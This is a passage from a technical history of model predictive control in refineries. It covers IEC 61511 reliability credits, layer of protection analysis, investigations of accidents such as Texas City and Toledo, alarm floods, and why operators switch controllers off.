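Keeping the control system separate from the safety system also lets MPC change setpoints freely. Ed Marszal, a longtime member of the ISA-84 committee, explains on the podcast of his consultancy Kenexis that a company could build its control system to the safety standard, but would then need change paperwork for every new setpoint. An MPC controller with 20 MVs that runs every minute can make 28,800 setpoint changes a day.

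Marszal also concedes that the 2016 edition requires full separation but then allows the two systems to share parts where this does not compromise the trip. The 61508 Association (2023) adds that when one vendor supplies both systems, the same people may design, modify and maintain both. It recommends separate teams, documents and procedures.

### How good a control system may be assumed to be

IEC 61511 limits how reliable engineers may assume an ordinary control system to be. If its failure could start an accident, they must assume it fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, which companies round to ten. If they count it as a safeguard, they may claim that it reduces risk by a factor of less than 10 under the 2003 edition and at most 10 under the 2016 edition.

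Marszal says in an episode on Kenexis's podcast that engineers complain about the first figure at every risk review, and that they have a point. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, more than plants seem to experience. The committee kept the figure partly because a lower rate would amount to claiming SIL 1 performance without the design and testing that SIL 1 requires. Another reason, he says, is that people make mistakes with control loops, such as leaving one in manual, and plants generally don't put changes to these loops through management of change. Skipping that process seems to conflict with the 1992 guidelines on computer programs.

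The 2016 edition also limits how many times the control system can count in one accident sequence. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal gives the example of a furnace whose tubes overheat when the liquid inside stops flowing. The control system runs the flow loop, an alarm on the tube temperature, and an automatic cut to minimum fire, but engineers may count only two of the three. If the flow loop's failure starts the accident, it is one of the two, so only one safeguard can count. That is usually the alarm, because the cut to minimum fire usually relies on the same flow sensor as the failed loop. If a pump failure outside the control system stops the flow, the alarm and the cut to minimum fire can both count.

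His reasoning is that the functions usually share a processor. Two functions with separate sensors, input and output circuits and valves can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but adding a third cannot raise that to 1,000 because the shared processor fails too often. A standby processor doesn't change this, since it takes over only if something detects the fault in the first.

The clauses that set these limits cover MPC as part of the basic process control system, without mentioning it. Engineers could in principle claim some credit for a limit inside MPC, such as a maximum column level, but the claim would be weak. MPC uses the same sensors and PID loops whose failure it would have to correct, most products treat limits on CVs as soft, and operators can switch MPC off. A controller with a service factor of 90 percent is off a tenth of the time, which alone equals the allowed failure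 probability of 1 in 10.

Under the 2003 edition, if a company chooses an ordinary industrial logic unit for a SIL 2 trip because of its track record, that unit must not use artificial intelligence or change its own configuration while running. The condition applies only to the trip, so a plant could still use a neural-network controller for ordinary control. Standards for AI in safety functions came later.

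### An overfilled column

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) combines these assumptions. The team takes one accident sequence, estimates how often the first fault happens, and multiplies that frequency by each independent safeguard's probability of failure.

Suppose liquid builds up in a distillation column because of a control failure. A level sensor may have failed, or an MPC controller with a wrong model may have raised the feed and cut the heat together. The figures below are illustrative:

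- A control failure of this kind, including MPC's own errors, happens once in 10 years.
- The high-level alarm and the operator's response fail 1 time in 10.
- The automatic trip that stops the feed fails 1 time in 100.
- The relief system fails 1 time in 100.

The accident frequency for one sequence is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year, or one accident per million years. A site with 50 such sequences could expect an accident every 20,000 years.

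MPC affects only the first number in this calculation. The trip compares one level with one fixed value, so it works the same way whether the high level came from a gain with the wrong sign or from a combination of limits that nobody had simulated. Engineers can test it by feeding it a false high level and checking that the valve closes. A plant can therefore accept a controller that nobody can fully verify, provided the hazard team has identified the dangerous condition and added a trip for it.

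The other factors also need evidence. The guidelines allow credit for an alarm only if a trained operator has a written response to follow and enough time to carry it out. Kenexis's Marszal accepts a factor of 100 for a relief valve if the team records where the figure came from. At Texas City the relief valves opened, but the drum they discharged into overflowed, so a factor of 100 would have given that column far too much credit.

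Multiplying is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm uses the same level sensor as the controller and that sensor fails, the alarm stays silent, so it gets no credit. The estimated accident frequency becomes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or one accident per 100,000 years. This is somewhat pessimistic, because not every control failure starts in the sensor. If half of them do, the figure is about one in 180,000 years. Under LOPA, the alarm still loses all its credit.

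Two separate sensors can still fail together, for example if the same sludge plugs both connections. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidelines describe a trip system that reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300, and warn against assuming that two of them would reduce it by a factor of ten million, because the same design error, maintenance mistake or frozen air line could disable both. Adding a simpler relay system with a factor of 130 to the first system gives a calculated factor of about 430,000, though the actual reduction is somewhat smaller.

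### Separate, tested and switched on

The trip's figure of 1 in 100 also depends on how often technicians test it. A trip can sit broken for months without anyone noticing, because it rarely has to act. If it develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and technicians test it every year, a fault lasts half a year on average before they find it, so the trip is out of action 1 percent of the time. If they test it only at planned shutdowns every three years, that rises to 3 percent.

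Testing or repairing a trip on a running unit often means bypassing it, which disables it. A trip that is bypassed for one month a year fails about 1 time in 11 when it is needed, instead of 1 in 100. Monthly tests would find hidden faults sooner, but if each test needs an eight-hour bypass, the trip is off for about 1.1 percent of the year, which cancels the gain.

| Condition | Alarm fails | Trip fails | Relief fails | One accident in about |
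|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers separate, tested and on | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 years |
| Trip tested every three years | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 330,000 years |
| Trip on bypass one month a year | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 110,000 years |
| Alarm reads the controller's failed sensor | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100,000 years |
| Trip reads the controller's failed sensor | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 years |
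| Alarm and trip both read it | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 years |

MPC makes the same errors in every row, but in the last row an error is a thousand times more likely to end in an accident. The MPC display would not show the operator this difference.

The standards therefore restrict bypasses. Under the 2003 edition, designers must limit the need for bypasses and protect the switches with keys or passwords, and an alarm or a procedure must alert the operator to any bypass. A bypass must also leave alarms and the manual shutdown working. The 2016 edition, IEC's *Functional safety*, adds written procedures for controlling each bypass and removing it afterwards. The 1992 guidelines had already warned that temporary changes had caused catastrophes and tended to become permanent without a time limit. Written rules don't guarantee protection, and later accidents showed how plants could lose several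 layers of it at once.

### What trips cost

Even a furnace trip that works as intended is expensive, because operators have to purge the firebox and relight the burners, and may have to restart a reactor or column. Marszal reports on Kenexis's podcast that some plants delay the trip on low flow because the tubes can survive for minutes or longer. In the meantime, the control system cuts the furnace to minimum fire. This avoids needless shutdowns, but it is safe only if the plant has correctly estimated how long the tubes can survive.

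Trips can also shut down a unit when nothing is wrong. Suppose each level sensor misses a real high level 1 time in 100 and falsely reports one every 20 years. If either of two independent sensors can trip the unit, a miss happens 1 time in 10,000, but a false trip happens every 10 years. If two out of three sensors must agree, the miss rate is about 3 in 10,000 and false trips become rare, but the unit needs a third sensor. IEC 61511 requires the specification to state the highest acceptable rate of false trips.

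A false trip is a safety problem as well as a cost, because every shutdown leads to a startup, and Amoco had found that incidents are far more likely during startups. If each restart carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident, a false trip every ten years would add one accident per million years. That equals the whole risk in the column example, but a LOPA of the overfilling sequence would leave it out.

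MPC can increase or decrease how often a plant needs its trips. Steadier control should reduce the number of upsets that reach a trip, but a unit that runs closer to its limits has less room for an upset. Neither the standards nor Marszal gives counts of trips before and after an MPC installation, so the net effect probably has to be determined for each unit.

The guidelines tell companies to compare the actual number of demands on a trip with the number they assumed, and to reconsider its safety level if there are more. They also warn that uncontrolled changes to the control system can increase demands. Above about one demand a year, they recommend a different calculation. With ten demands a year, multiplying by the trip's 1 in 100 chance of failing on demand gives a failure every ten years, although the trip in the example breaks only once in 50. The risk then depends on how often the trip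 breaks, because the next demand will come within weeks.

In the worked example, if tighter operation raised the demands on the column's protection from one every ten years to one a year, the accident frequency would rise to one per 100,000 years, even with the alarm, trip and relief valves unchanged.

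## What accidents showed about automation and operators, 1994 to 2022

The risk estimate for an overfilled column is based on the assumptions that an operator responds correctly to nine alarms in ten, that a trip will cut the feed, and that the relief valves discharge somewhere safe. In several refinery accidents between 1994 and 2022, at least one of these assumptions was false. The upsets differed, but each time people had to work out for themselves, from poor information, what a large, interconnected plant was doing.

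### Full vessels and normal readings

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The operators kept the catalytic cracker running. A liquid outlet valve on one of its columns had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. The column filled, its relief valves opened, and liquid overfilled the drum that protects the flare. A corroded pipe then broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms. They had no screen that showed the flows into and out of the column together.

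The tower at Texas City filled in a similar way in 2005, but during a startup. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to CSB's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The control system followed its instructions to pump liquid in while the bottom valve stayed closed. A high-level alarm came on at 3:05 a.m., about ten hours before the explosion, and stayed on. Operators often filled the tower past the top of its level instrument during startups, so an active alarm was not unusual. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) quotes CSB's lead investigator as saying several other alarms never went off.

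The level reading was worse than no reading because it drifted down while the tower filled. Technicians had calibrated the instrument for a liquid of the wrong density, and the contents became less dense as they warmed up. An MPC controller would probably not have rejected the reading, because it stayed within the normal range.

In its preliminary findings, CSB (2005) concluded that BP should not have started the tower with its existing faults. BP's final report, as summarized in EHS Today's *BP* (2005), stressed that staff had not followed procedures. Both accounts can be true, but they lead to different fixes. CSB wanted towers to have an automatic control to prevent overfilling and a console display of the flows in and out, but in 2022 a tower at another BP refinery, in Toledo, Ohio, had neither.

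### Toledo, September 19 and 20, 2022

CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes the accident almost minute by minute, starting the evening before. Naphtha, a light, flammable liquid that leaves the top of a crude oil tower, collected in a drum along with some water, which settled to the bottom. During a maintenance shutdown that summer, the refinery had replaced the instrument that measured the water. Nobody told the operators that water would now begin to spill into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69 percent, instead of 100 percent as with the old instrument.

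Just after 7 p.m. on September 19, an operator partly closed the water valve, which was under manual control, to send more water to another unit. An alarm sounded when the reading reached 60 percent, and the operator acknowledged it. Shortly before midnight the reading leveled off at 69 percent. The water was overflowing, but anyone glancing at the trend could have concluded that it had stopped rising.

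The ordinary control loops then spread the problem through the refinery. Water reached the gas plant, where a tower uses naphtha to wash sulfur compounds out of fuel gas. The water cooled the bottom of the tower, so less vapor rose and liquid fell from the trays. The level controller opened a valve to drain the extra liquid, which raised the level in the next drum. That drum's controller opened its own valve to 56 percent, from its usual 30 to 40 percent, and pressure rose in the heat exchangers ahead of the hydrotreater. At 3:20 a.m. a relief valve opened.

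Each of these loops worked as designed, keeping its own level under control by sending the surge to the next vessel. MPC exists partly to coordinate loops like these, but it can do so only for effects in its model, and a project team would be unlikely to include water in the naphtha.

More relief valves opened in the morning, and one shook its pipe so hard that a small drain line broke off at 8:12 a.m. About 64,000 pounds of naphtha escaped without igniting. The refinery shut down the hydrotreater and bypassed the gas plant but kept the crude tower running, which left only one route for the tower's naphtha. The valve on that route was wide open for much of the afternoon, and its flow meter was at the top of its range, so the operators could not tell how much was going through. The tower's pressure went above its lowest relief setting 11 times during the day shift.

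Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down or recirculating its oil without fresh feed. They decided to do neither. One of them wrote a summary of the meeting in an email and never sent it.

The night shift had two people at a console that one person normally ran. The regular operator had worked there alone for less than a month. At 4:56 p.m. an operator began cutting the light crude oil, about a third of the feed, to make less naphtha, and had cut it to zero by 5:10. A pump on the heavy crude line automatically sped up to keep the total feed constant, so the feed abruptly became heavier. When the new mixture reached the tower about 40 minutes later, temperatures rose sharply and vapor surged to the top. The naphtha drum went from 47 to 89 percent full in five minutes.

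An operator then opened the valve from the drum to the gas plant, thinking the idle plant could hold the excess. The move was improvised, but overfilling the drum could have sent liquid into a compressor. The operators did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower. The tower filled in about 14 minutes, and naphtha ran backward out of the tower's gas inlet and through the open bypass. At 6:09 p.m. it reached the drum that supplies fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces, and by 6:20 it was in the furnaces.

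The fuel gas drum had two level instruments. One read 100 percent. The other calculated the level from the weight of the liquid, and technicians had calibrated it for a water solution. With the lighter naphtha, it stuck at about 67 percent and never reached its highest alarm. Workers outside believed they were draining the usual nonflammable mixture of water and amine, a chemical that removes sulfur. Two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened extra valves and removed a flange to empty the drum faster, and naphtha poured onto the ground. A nearby gas detector reached the top of its scale at 6:39 p.m., but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. The vapor ignited at 6:46, killing both brothers. At 7:04 an operator realized where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve.

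### An alarm every nine seconds

A person can analyze and act on about 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and engineers generally call anything above that rate at one console an alarm flood. From 6:50 a.m. to 6:49 p.m. on September 20, the Toledo console recorded 3,712 alarms, or about one every 12 seconds. In the minutes after the fuel gas drum filled, one arrived every nine seconds. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., and the operator radioed the outside crew about six minutes later.

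One of the alarms, for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, indicated the cause. It was the most frequent alarm of the last 75 minutes and went off 22 times in a single minute at 6:30 p.m., but CSB found no sign that anyone acted on it. Six alarms produced nearly half of the 765 activations in that period. Standard settings that make an alarm wait a few seconds, or stay on until the reading is well clear of the limit, would have removed many of the repeats. At 6:06 p.m., three minutes before naphtha reached the fuel gas drum, an operator had temporarily silenced both high-level alarms on the gas plant's tower.

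The monthly statistics gave little warning:

| Period in 2022 | Alarms per hour | Share of 10-minute periods in flood |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.9 | 0.2% |
| July (startup) | 31.2 | 13.1% |
| September 19 | 9.5 | 0.7% |
| September 20 | 254.5 | 68.8% |

The American alarm standard recommends that a console be in flood less than about 1 percent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. That is 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, so a console could pass even if one operator had spent seven hours of a single shift in a flood. CSB asked for targets for each flood, including its length and peak rate.

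At Toledo, the same upset that made the alarm necessary also produced the flood of alarms. This undermines the usual assumption that an alarm fails one time in ten, whatever caused the upset. For a large upset, an analyst should probably give the alarm much less credit, or none.

When the fuel gas drum filled, outside operators drained it as usual, but this was also inadequate. BP later estimated that the line to the closed flare system could drain about 9,800 barrels a day, while more than 18,700 were flowing into the gas plant. Closing one valve from the console would have stopped the flow, but no written procedure for a high level in that drum included that step.

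### A safeguard that BP deleted

BP's designers had planned to prevent the overflow automatically. If a separate instrument showed that the level in the gas plant's tower was too high, the control system would close the naphtha valve. The team deleted this function in September 2016, during the layer of protection analysis for the new plant. According to a comment in the project files, the relief valve was enough by itself, and the automatic closure was "good design" but not an independent protection layer.

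The team had considered that a tower might burst from too much pressure, but not that one might fill up to a side pipe and overflow into the fuel gas system. A relief valve at the top protects against the burst but not against the overflow. In its own guidance on overfilling, BP accepted this kind of automatic closure as a protection layer if the plant also had an independent high-level alarm.

The rules on credit rightly stop a company from relying too much on its control system, but they also led to the deletion. A team that looks only for enough credit has a reason to remove any function that adds none, even one that would have worked. A team could easily leave out a limit on the tower level inside an MPC controller for the same reason.

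BP had another chance in November 2019. During a loss of steam, operators opened the same valve, and naphtha took the same path into the fuel gas drum. They closed the valve before the naphtha reached the furnaces. The investigation dealt only with the ice-like plug that had blocked a pipe in the gas plant. Three months later, a team reviewed the gas plant's hazards without considering this incident, because the fuel gas drum was covered in the crude unit's review.

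### Accidents outside steady operation

Toledo's crude tower was running throughout, though far from normally. Other accidents happened when units were in states that their usual automation does not cover at all.

On January 21, 1997, a hydrocracker began to overheat at Tosco's Avon refinery in California. A hydrocracker breaks heavy oil with hydrogen at high pressure, and the reaction gives off heat, so a hot spot can keep getting hotter. The operators had to piece the temperatures together from several instrument systems, one of them on a panel outdoors beneath the reactor. Some readings fluctuated, and the operators doubted them. The written rule was to release the pressure when a temperature went above 800 degrees Fahrenheit, but a person had to start the release, and nobody did. A pipe burst, killing an operator at the outdoor panel and injuring 46 other people. Plants now often give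 this kind of decision to an automatic trip, because a runaway reaction leaves no time for people to agree on which thermometer is right.

The 2018 explosion at the refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, happened while operators were shutting down the cracker for maintenance. Air from the regenerator leaked through a worn catalyst valve into the reactor and on into the equipment that recovers light gases, where two vessels exploded. CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) reports that fragments flew up to 1,200 feet. One punctured a tank of hot asphalt, and about 17,000 barrels spilled and burned. Thirty-six workers sought medical attention, and the city evacuated 2,507 residents. Many refineries keep air and oil apart during a shutdown by filling the reactor with steam at a higher pressure than the vessels on either side. Superior did not do this and lacked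 some of the instruments needed for it.

A cracker's MPC model does not describe a unit without oil, and plants switch the controller off for a shutdown. Operators then have to move the unit through its most unusual states with less automation than on an ordinary day.

### Where control systems go wrong

The UK's Health and Safety Executive looked at a wider set of failures in HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a guide to why control systems fail. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives its figures for the primary causes of 34 incidents:

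| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

By these figures, about 65 percent of the failures were already present when the system started running. The sample is so small that even if it were random, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 27 to 61 percent. It was not random, because HSE chose cases to teach from. The incidents are also old, since the analysis is unchanged from the first edition of 1995 and predates most MPC installations. Choosing a single primary cause also takes judgment. At Toledo, the deleted function was a specification failure and the recalibrated water instrument was a change after commissioning, and the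 accident would not have happened without both.

The categories still fit MPC reasonably well. The flooding limit missing from the Kårstø controller was a gap in its specification, and retuning a PID loop after the step test is a change after commissioning.

### Whether an MPC controller has caused an accident

As far as the investigations show, no move by an MPC controller started any of the accidents described here. That is weak evidence about MPC in general. CSB does not mention "advanced process control" or "multivariable" control in its chapters on the events at Toledo, the alarms and BP's earlier accidents, so a reader of those chapters cannot tell whether the crude unit had an MPC controller or, if it did, when it was on.

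MPC could cause an upset if an analyzer froze. Suppose the analyzer sticks at 4.5 percent impurity, the limit is 5 percent, and each unit of steam removed adds 0.5 points. To save energy, the controller cuts the steam by one unit and predicts 5 percent. The impurity rises to 5 percent, but the analyzer still reads 4.5. The controller attributes the difference to a disturbance that lowered the impurity, corrects its prediction and cuts another unit. It continues until the steam reaches its lower limit. If the operator has set that limit three units below the starting point, the real impurity ends at 6 percent and the plant has some bad product. If the frozen instrument measures a furnace temperature instead, the controller keeps adding fuel in the same way until the fuel limit or a trip stops it.

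Sound protective layers could explain why such errors, which surely happen, seldom appear in accident reports. If each of the 4,500 controllers in 1999 made one dangerous error every ten years, there would be 450 errors a year. With an alarm, a trip and a relief system behind each controller, and the failure rates from the column example, the industry would have an accident from this cause about once in 220 years. If every trip shared a failed sensor with its controller, there would be one about every two years. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a record with few accidents would be due mostly to the trips, and would be weak evidence of how often the controllers are wrong.

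Another explanation is that the controllers are off when accidents happen. Operators take over during startups, shutdowns and large upsets. One Toledo operator, recalling the period shortly before the fire, said "almost everything's in manual". A controller that runs only when the plant is steady will have a good safety record partly because accidents are less likely then. Any comparison of accident rates with MPC on and off has the same problem.

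The record could also be incomplete. CSB investigates releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial damage, so a bad gain that ends in a furnace trip is normally recorded only in the company's own files. Even after a serious accident, an MPC move can be hard to spot because it appears in the data as a PID loop following a new setpoint, just as it would if an operator had typed in the setpoint. Data can also be missing. One of the level instruments on Toledo's fuel gas drum stopped sending readings to the plant's data archive in August 2021, and the refinery restored the recording only after the fire.

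These explanations can all be true, and the public reports do not show how much each contributes. The best supported is that controllers are off during upsets, because this follows from how plants operate. Investigators could help settle the matter with little effort by recording, for each accident, whether the unit had MPC, when it was last on, and which limits it was holding.

### Whether MPC could have prevented one

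On February 18, 2015, the cracker at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, was on standby after an equipment problem. Steam in the reactor and a bed of catalyst above a closed valve were supposed to keep oil vapor out of the regenerator. But the valve had worn, so the catalyst drained away. Operators then reduced the steam so that mechanics could work downstream. Oil vapor flowed back through the regenerator and exploded in a device that removes dust from the exhaust gas with high-voltage electricity. In the Superior accident, the leak went in the opposite direction, and air reached the oil side.

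*Operation Safety of Fluid Catalytic Cracking Process Via Model Predictive Control*, a 2019 conference paper, describes an attempt to replay the accident with a different controller. The researchers modeled the cracker and its main column in a commercial simulator and checked part of the model against data in the CSB's report. They fitted a simpler model to the simulated runs and gave it to an MPC controller with an added safety limit. They then compared the controller with other methods under several sizes of the main disturbance. The abstract gives no results.

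Garcia (2021), in *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes*, a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, shows how a limit of this kind works. It combines several measurements into one number, the safeness index. The example is a simulated drum that separates vapor from liquid at 25 degrees Celsius and 10 bar. Its relief valve opens at 10.5 bar, and the vessel can stand 12. If *T* and *P* are the amounts by which temperature and pressure exceed their normal values (or zero when they are below), the index is

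*S* = 1000 (*T*/25)² + 3000 (*P*/10)²

At normal temperature the relief valve opens when *S* is 7.5, so Garcia set the controller's limit at 6. An extra 0.35 bar gives an *S* of 3.7, and an extra 1.5 degrees gives 3.6. Either is acceptable alone, but together they give 7.3, which exceeds the limit. Separate limits on temperature and pressure would not catch this combination. The limit is soft, and the penalty for exceeding it grows about fivefold with each additional unit of *S*.

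The controller could change only the heat going into the drum. Garcia tested it by partly closing the valve that lets vapor out, which makes the pressure rise. When the vapor valve went from 50 to 45 percent open, the controller cut the heat and the index stayed below its limit of 6. At 35 percent, the controller turned the heat off completely, and the index exceeded the limit for a few seconds, but the relief valve stayed shut. At 10 percent, turning off the heat was not enough and the relief valve opened. The controller could therefore keep the relief valve from opening in a moderate upset, but the relief valve was still necessary for a large one.

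These conditions were favorable. The sensors were correct, the controller recalculated every half second instead of every minute, and the heat responded almost immediately.

Garcia thinks that Torrance could have been prevented by coordinating process control with the emergency systems, so that the plant would run at limited capacity until a failed emergency system was restored. The idea is reasonable, but replaying the accident in a simulation is a weak test of it, because whoever builds the simulation already knows which accident is coming, which variables matter and how large the disturbance was. The Torrance cracker was on standby, so its usual MPC was probably off, and the barrier failed because of a worn valve. A controller could react to that only if the simulation gave it a measurement that revealed the leak and something to adjust in response, such as the steam. Such a study would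 first have to establish whether the real unit offered both.

A replay also shows only the index's benefits. An index strict enough to prevent the Torrance explosion might cut production or force a shutdown on many days when nothing was wrong, and each of those interventions would carry its own risk. A more convincing study would fix the index and its settings first, then test them on accidents and ordinary upsets that its designers had not seen, including some with frozen or drifting sensors, and report both the false interventions and the explosions avoided.

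## Why operators switched controllers off, and what kept them in use, 1995 to 2020

Console operators normally take over from MPC in an upset. Many also overruled it when little was wrong with the unit. Boder writes in *Switching off* that operators have the final say on most sites. They can switch the whole controller off, drop one variable from it, or clamp it, which means narrowing its limits until it can hardly move anything.

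| What the operator does | What the controller still does | Does it count as on? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the controller off | Nothing; the PID loops hold their last setpoints | No |
| Drops one variable | Controls the remaining variables | Yes |
| Clamps the limits | Recalculates every minute but can change very little | Yes |

Boder, a consultant with 39 years in industry, once examined an optimizer that ran several controllers on a catalytic cracker and the columns after it. The operators had kept it switched off for a long time. He found nearly all the basic controllers at a limit, so the optimizer had nothing to move. Over time, the operators had clamped most of the flows, temperatures and pressures, along with many of the limits on product quality, valve positions and column pressure drops. In effect, they had gone back to choosing the setpoints themselves. Boder has seen this problem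 with such controllers more often than any other.

Operators may have had a good reason for each clamp when they set it. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, explain why clamps can stay in place after that reason is gone. An operator tightens a limit because an instrument is faulty or conditions are unusual. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people can forget to restore the limit.

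### How one clamp can reverse a move

A forgotten clamp on one variable can make the controller move another in the wrong direction. Suppose a column that removes ethane has two MVs, the feed and the steam that boils the liquid at the bottom. In arbitrary units, one more unit of feed raises the ethane in the bottom product by 0.5 and the pressure drop across the column by 0.2. One more unit of steam lowers the ethane by 0.5 and raises the pressure drop by 0.3. A unit of feed earns ten times what a unit of steam costs. The ethane is at its limit and the pressure drop is 2 below its limit. A lighter feed then arrives that would push the ethane 1 above its limit.

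With both MVs free, the most profitable move is to add 4.8 units of steam and 2.8 units of feed, which puts the ethane and the pressure drop at their limits. Suppose that two weeks earlier an operator capped the steam at its present value because of a faulty meter, and nobody removed the cap after the repair. The controller can then correct the ethane only by changing the feed, so it cuts the feed by 2 units.

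An operator watching the feed could not tell that the cap had caused the cut. If the new feed would have pushed the ethane 4 above its limit, the controller would have cut the feed by 0.8 even without a clamp, because the column would have reached its pressure-drop limit.

Elnawawi and colleagues investigated a case of this second kind at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia. Its cracker had one controller with 44 inputs (MVs and measured disturbances) and 64 CVs. The target for the cracker's feed suddenly dropped because of a problem well downstream, in the column that removes ethane. The controller had been adding steam there for several hours to keep the ethane and a tray temperature within limits. When the column's pressure drop rose sharply, the controller cut the feed. The plant's engineers thought the most likely cause was a lighter crude oil and a build-up of ethane in the column.

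### Why a correct move can look wrong

Operators who learned their unit through PID loops expect each loop to bring its own measurement back to target. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) uses a paper machine to show how MPC breaks this expectation. Steam dries the paper in several sections. With single loops, the steam in section 4 controls the moisture at the size press, a treatment step partway along, and the steam in section 5 controls the moisture at the reel, where the machine winds the finished paper.

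A disturbance pushes the paper's moisture off target at both the size press and the reel, and the section 5 steam reaches its upper limit. With single loops, the moisture at the size press returns to target, but the paper at the reel stays too wet. MPC instead adds more steam in section 4, which makes the paper at the size press drier than its target but brings the paper at the reel closer to its own.

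For example, suppose the paper is on target at the size press but 1 point too wet at the reel, and extra steam in section 4 lowers the moisture equally at both. If the two errors count equally, the controller adds enough steam to leave the paper 0.5 points too dry at the size press and 0.5 points too wet at the reel, which reduces the sum of the squared errors from 1 to 0.5. If the reel error counts four times as much, the paper ends up 0.8 points too dry at the size press and 0.2 points too wet at the reel.

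Forbes and colleagues write that some operators see at once what has happened but many do not. To someone used to single loops, the controller seems to have overreacted, because a measurement that could have been on target is now below it. The obvious correction, cutting the section 4 steam, makes the finished paper wetter. This system has only two MVs and two CVs, while the controller on the Burnaby cracker had more than a hundred variables.

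An operator's experience of the unit can also mislead. In the column example, one more unit of feed raises the pressure drop by 0.2 if nothing else changes, and an operator who has run the column by hand will know roughly that figure. But when MPC is holding the ethane at its limit, it adds a unit of steam with every unit of feed, so the pressure drop rises by 0.5. Engineers calculate these combined effects by rearranging the table of gains around the active limits, a method they call partial pivoting. Elnawawi and colleagues warn that in some combinations the effect of an MV on a CV changes sign.

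The other case at Burnaby involved safety. Over about 14 hours, during an upset in the cracker, the controller repeatedly lowered the temperature at the top of the riser, the pipe where the oil cracks. It normally held this temperature at its upper limit. The pressure difference across the valve that feeds hot catalyst to the riser had fallen to its lower limit, and if it falls too far, oil can flow backwards into the regenerator and explode. The controller could raise the pressure difference by changing the pressure balance between the two vessels, the riser temperature or the feed rate. The pressure balance was already at its limit, and the costs engineers had set when they designed the controller made the temperature the next choice. A lower temperature needs less catalyst, so the valve closes a little and the pressure difference rises. An operator who put the temperature back up to recover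 lost product would have reopened the valve and reduced that safety margin.

### What trust followed

In 1996, Muir and Moray reported two experiments in which people ran a simulated plant and could choose between automatic and manual control. Participants' ratings of their trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even when it had no effect on how well the plant ran. People used the automation when they trusted it and used manual control when they distrusted it.

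When one function of an automatic component behaved badly, people also trusted the component's other functions less, but their trust in independent components did not fall. This suggests that a bad model for one valve could make an operator lose trust in everything else an MPC controller does. Similarly, Boder writes that in practice operators tend to switch off the entire controller when a problem appears and do not always try to isolate the fault, so he expects large controllers to be switched off needlessly more often than small ones.

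Forbes and colleagues recommend considering several smaller controllers for the same reason. Operators can turn one off and leave the others running, and engineers have fewer models to check when something goes wrong. But no single calculation then optimizes the whole unit. In the Burnaby feed case, separate controllers for the cracker and the ethane column would have needed some other signal to cut the cracker's feed.

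The experiments did not involve MPC, and the participants had nothing to lose in a simulation. Observations in real control rooms are less systematic but support the same conclusion. *Understanding your user* (Husøy, Enkerud and Graven, 2013) describes ABB researchers' visits to an offshore oil rig, three gas plants and a refinery in Norway and India. Two or three of them spent three or four days at each site, watching operators and asking them to explain what they were doing. Several times, operators who disliked where MPC was taking the process switched to manual, steadied it and then switched MPC back on. They could have adjusted the controller's settings, but they seemed to find it easier to do the job themselves. An operator who takes over for half an hour and then hands back control is using the controller much as its designers intended. Forbes and colleagues were more worried about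 operators who switch it off whenever they don't understand a move and leave it off for the rest of the shift.

Some operators preferred manual control. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge mentioned a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought operators valued their skill because it gave them status and assured them that they could take over if necessary. Boder compares such operators to drivers who dislike cruise control, and has usually found that training helps.

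### When the operator is right

Operators often have good reasons to overrule a controller. It may lack a limit that matters, either because the project team missed it or because the plant has changed. Its model may be wrong, or a failed sensor may still give readings within the normal range, as in the earlier example of the frozen analyzer. The optimizer may have the wrong prices and push the unit towards the wrong limit. Boder also considers it reasonable for a shift to turn the controller off if the engineers left that shift out of the training.

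Operators sometimes have to enter a setpoint they don't want the process to reach, to keep a controller from making an upset worse. For *Plant + Control System + Human* (2003), Krebsbach and Musliner watched operators at more than five refineries for over a week in total. They describe a cracker that lost half its combustion air when a blower failed. The riser temperature fell, and the PID loop that controlled it was about to add more catalyst, its usual response to a low temperature. With so little air, that would have lowered the temperature further. The plant's official procedure was to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint, which kept the loop from adding catalyst. MPC has the same weakness, since its model also assumes conditions that can stop being true.

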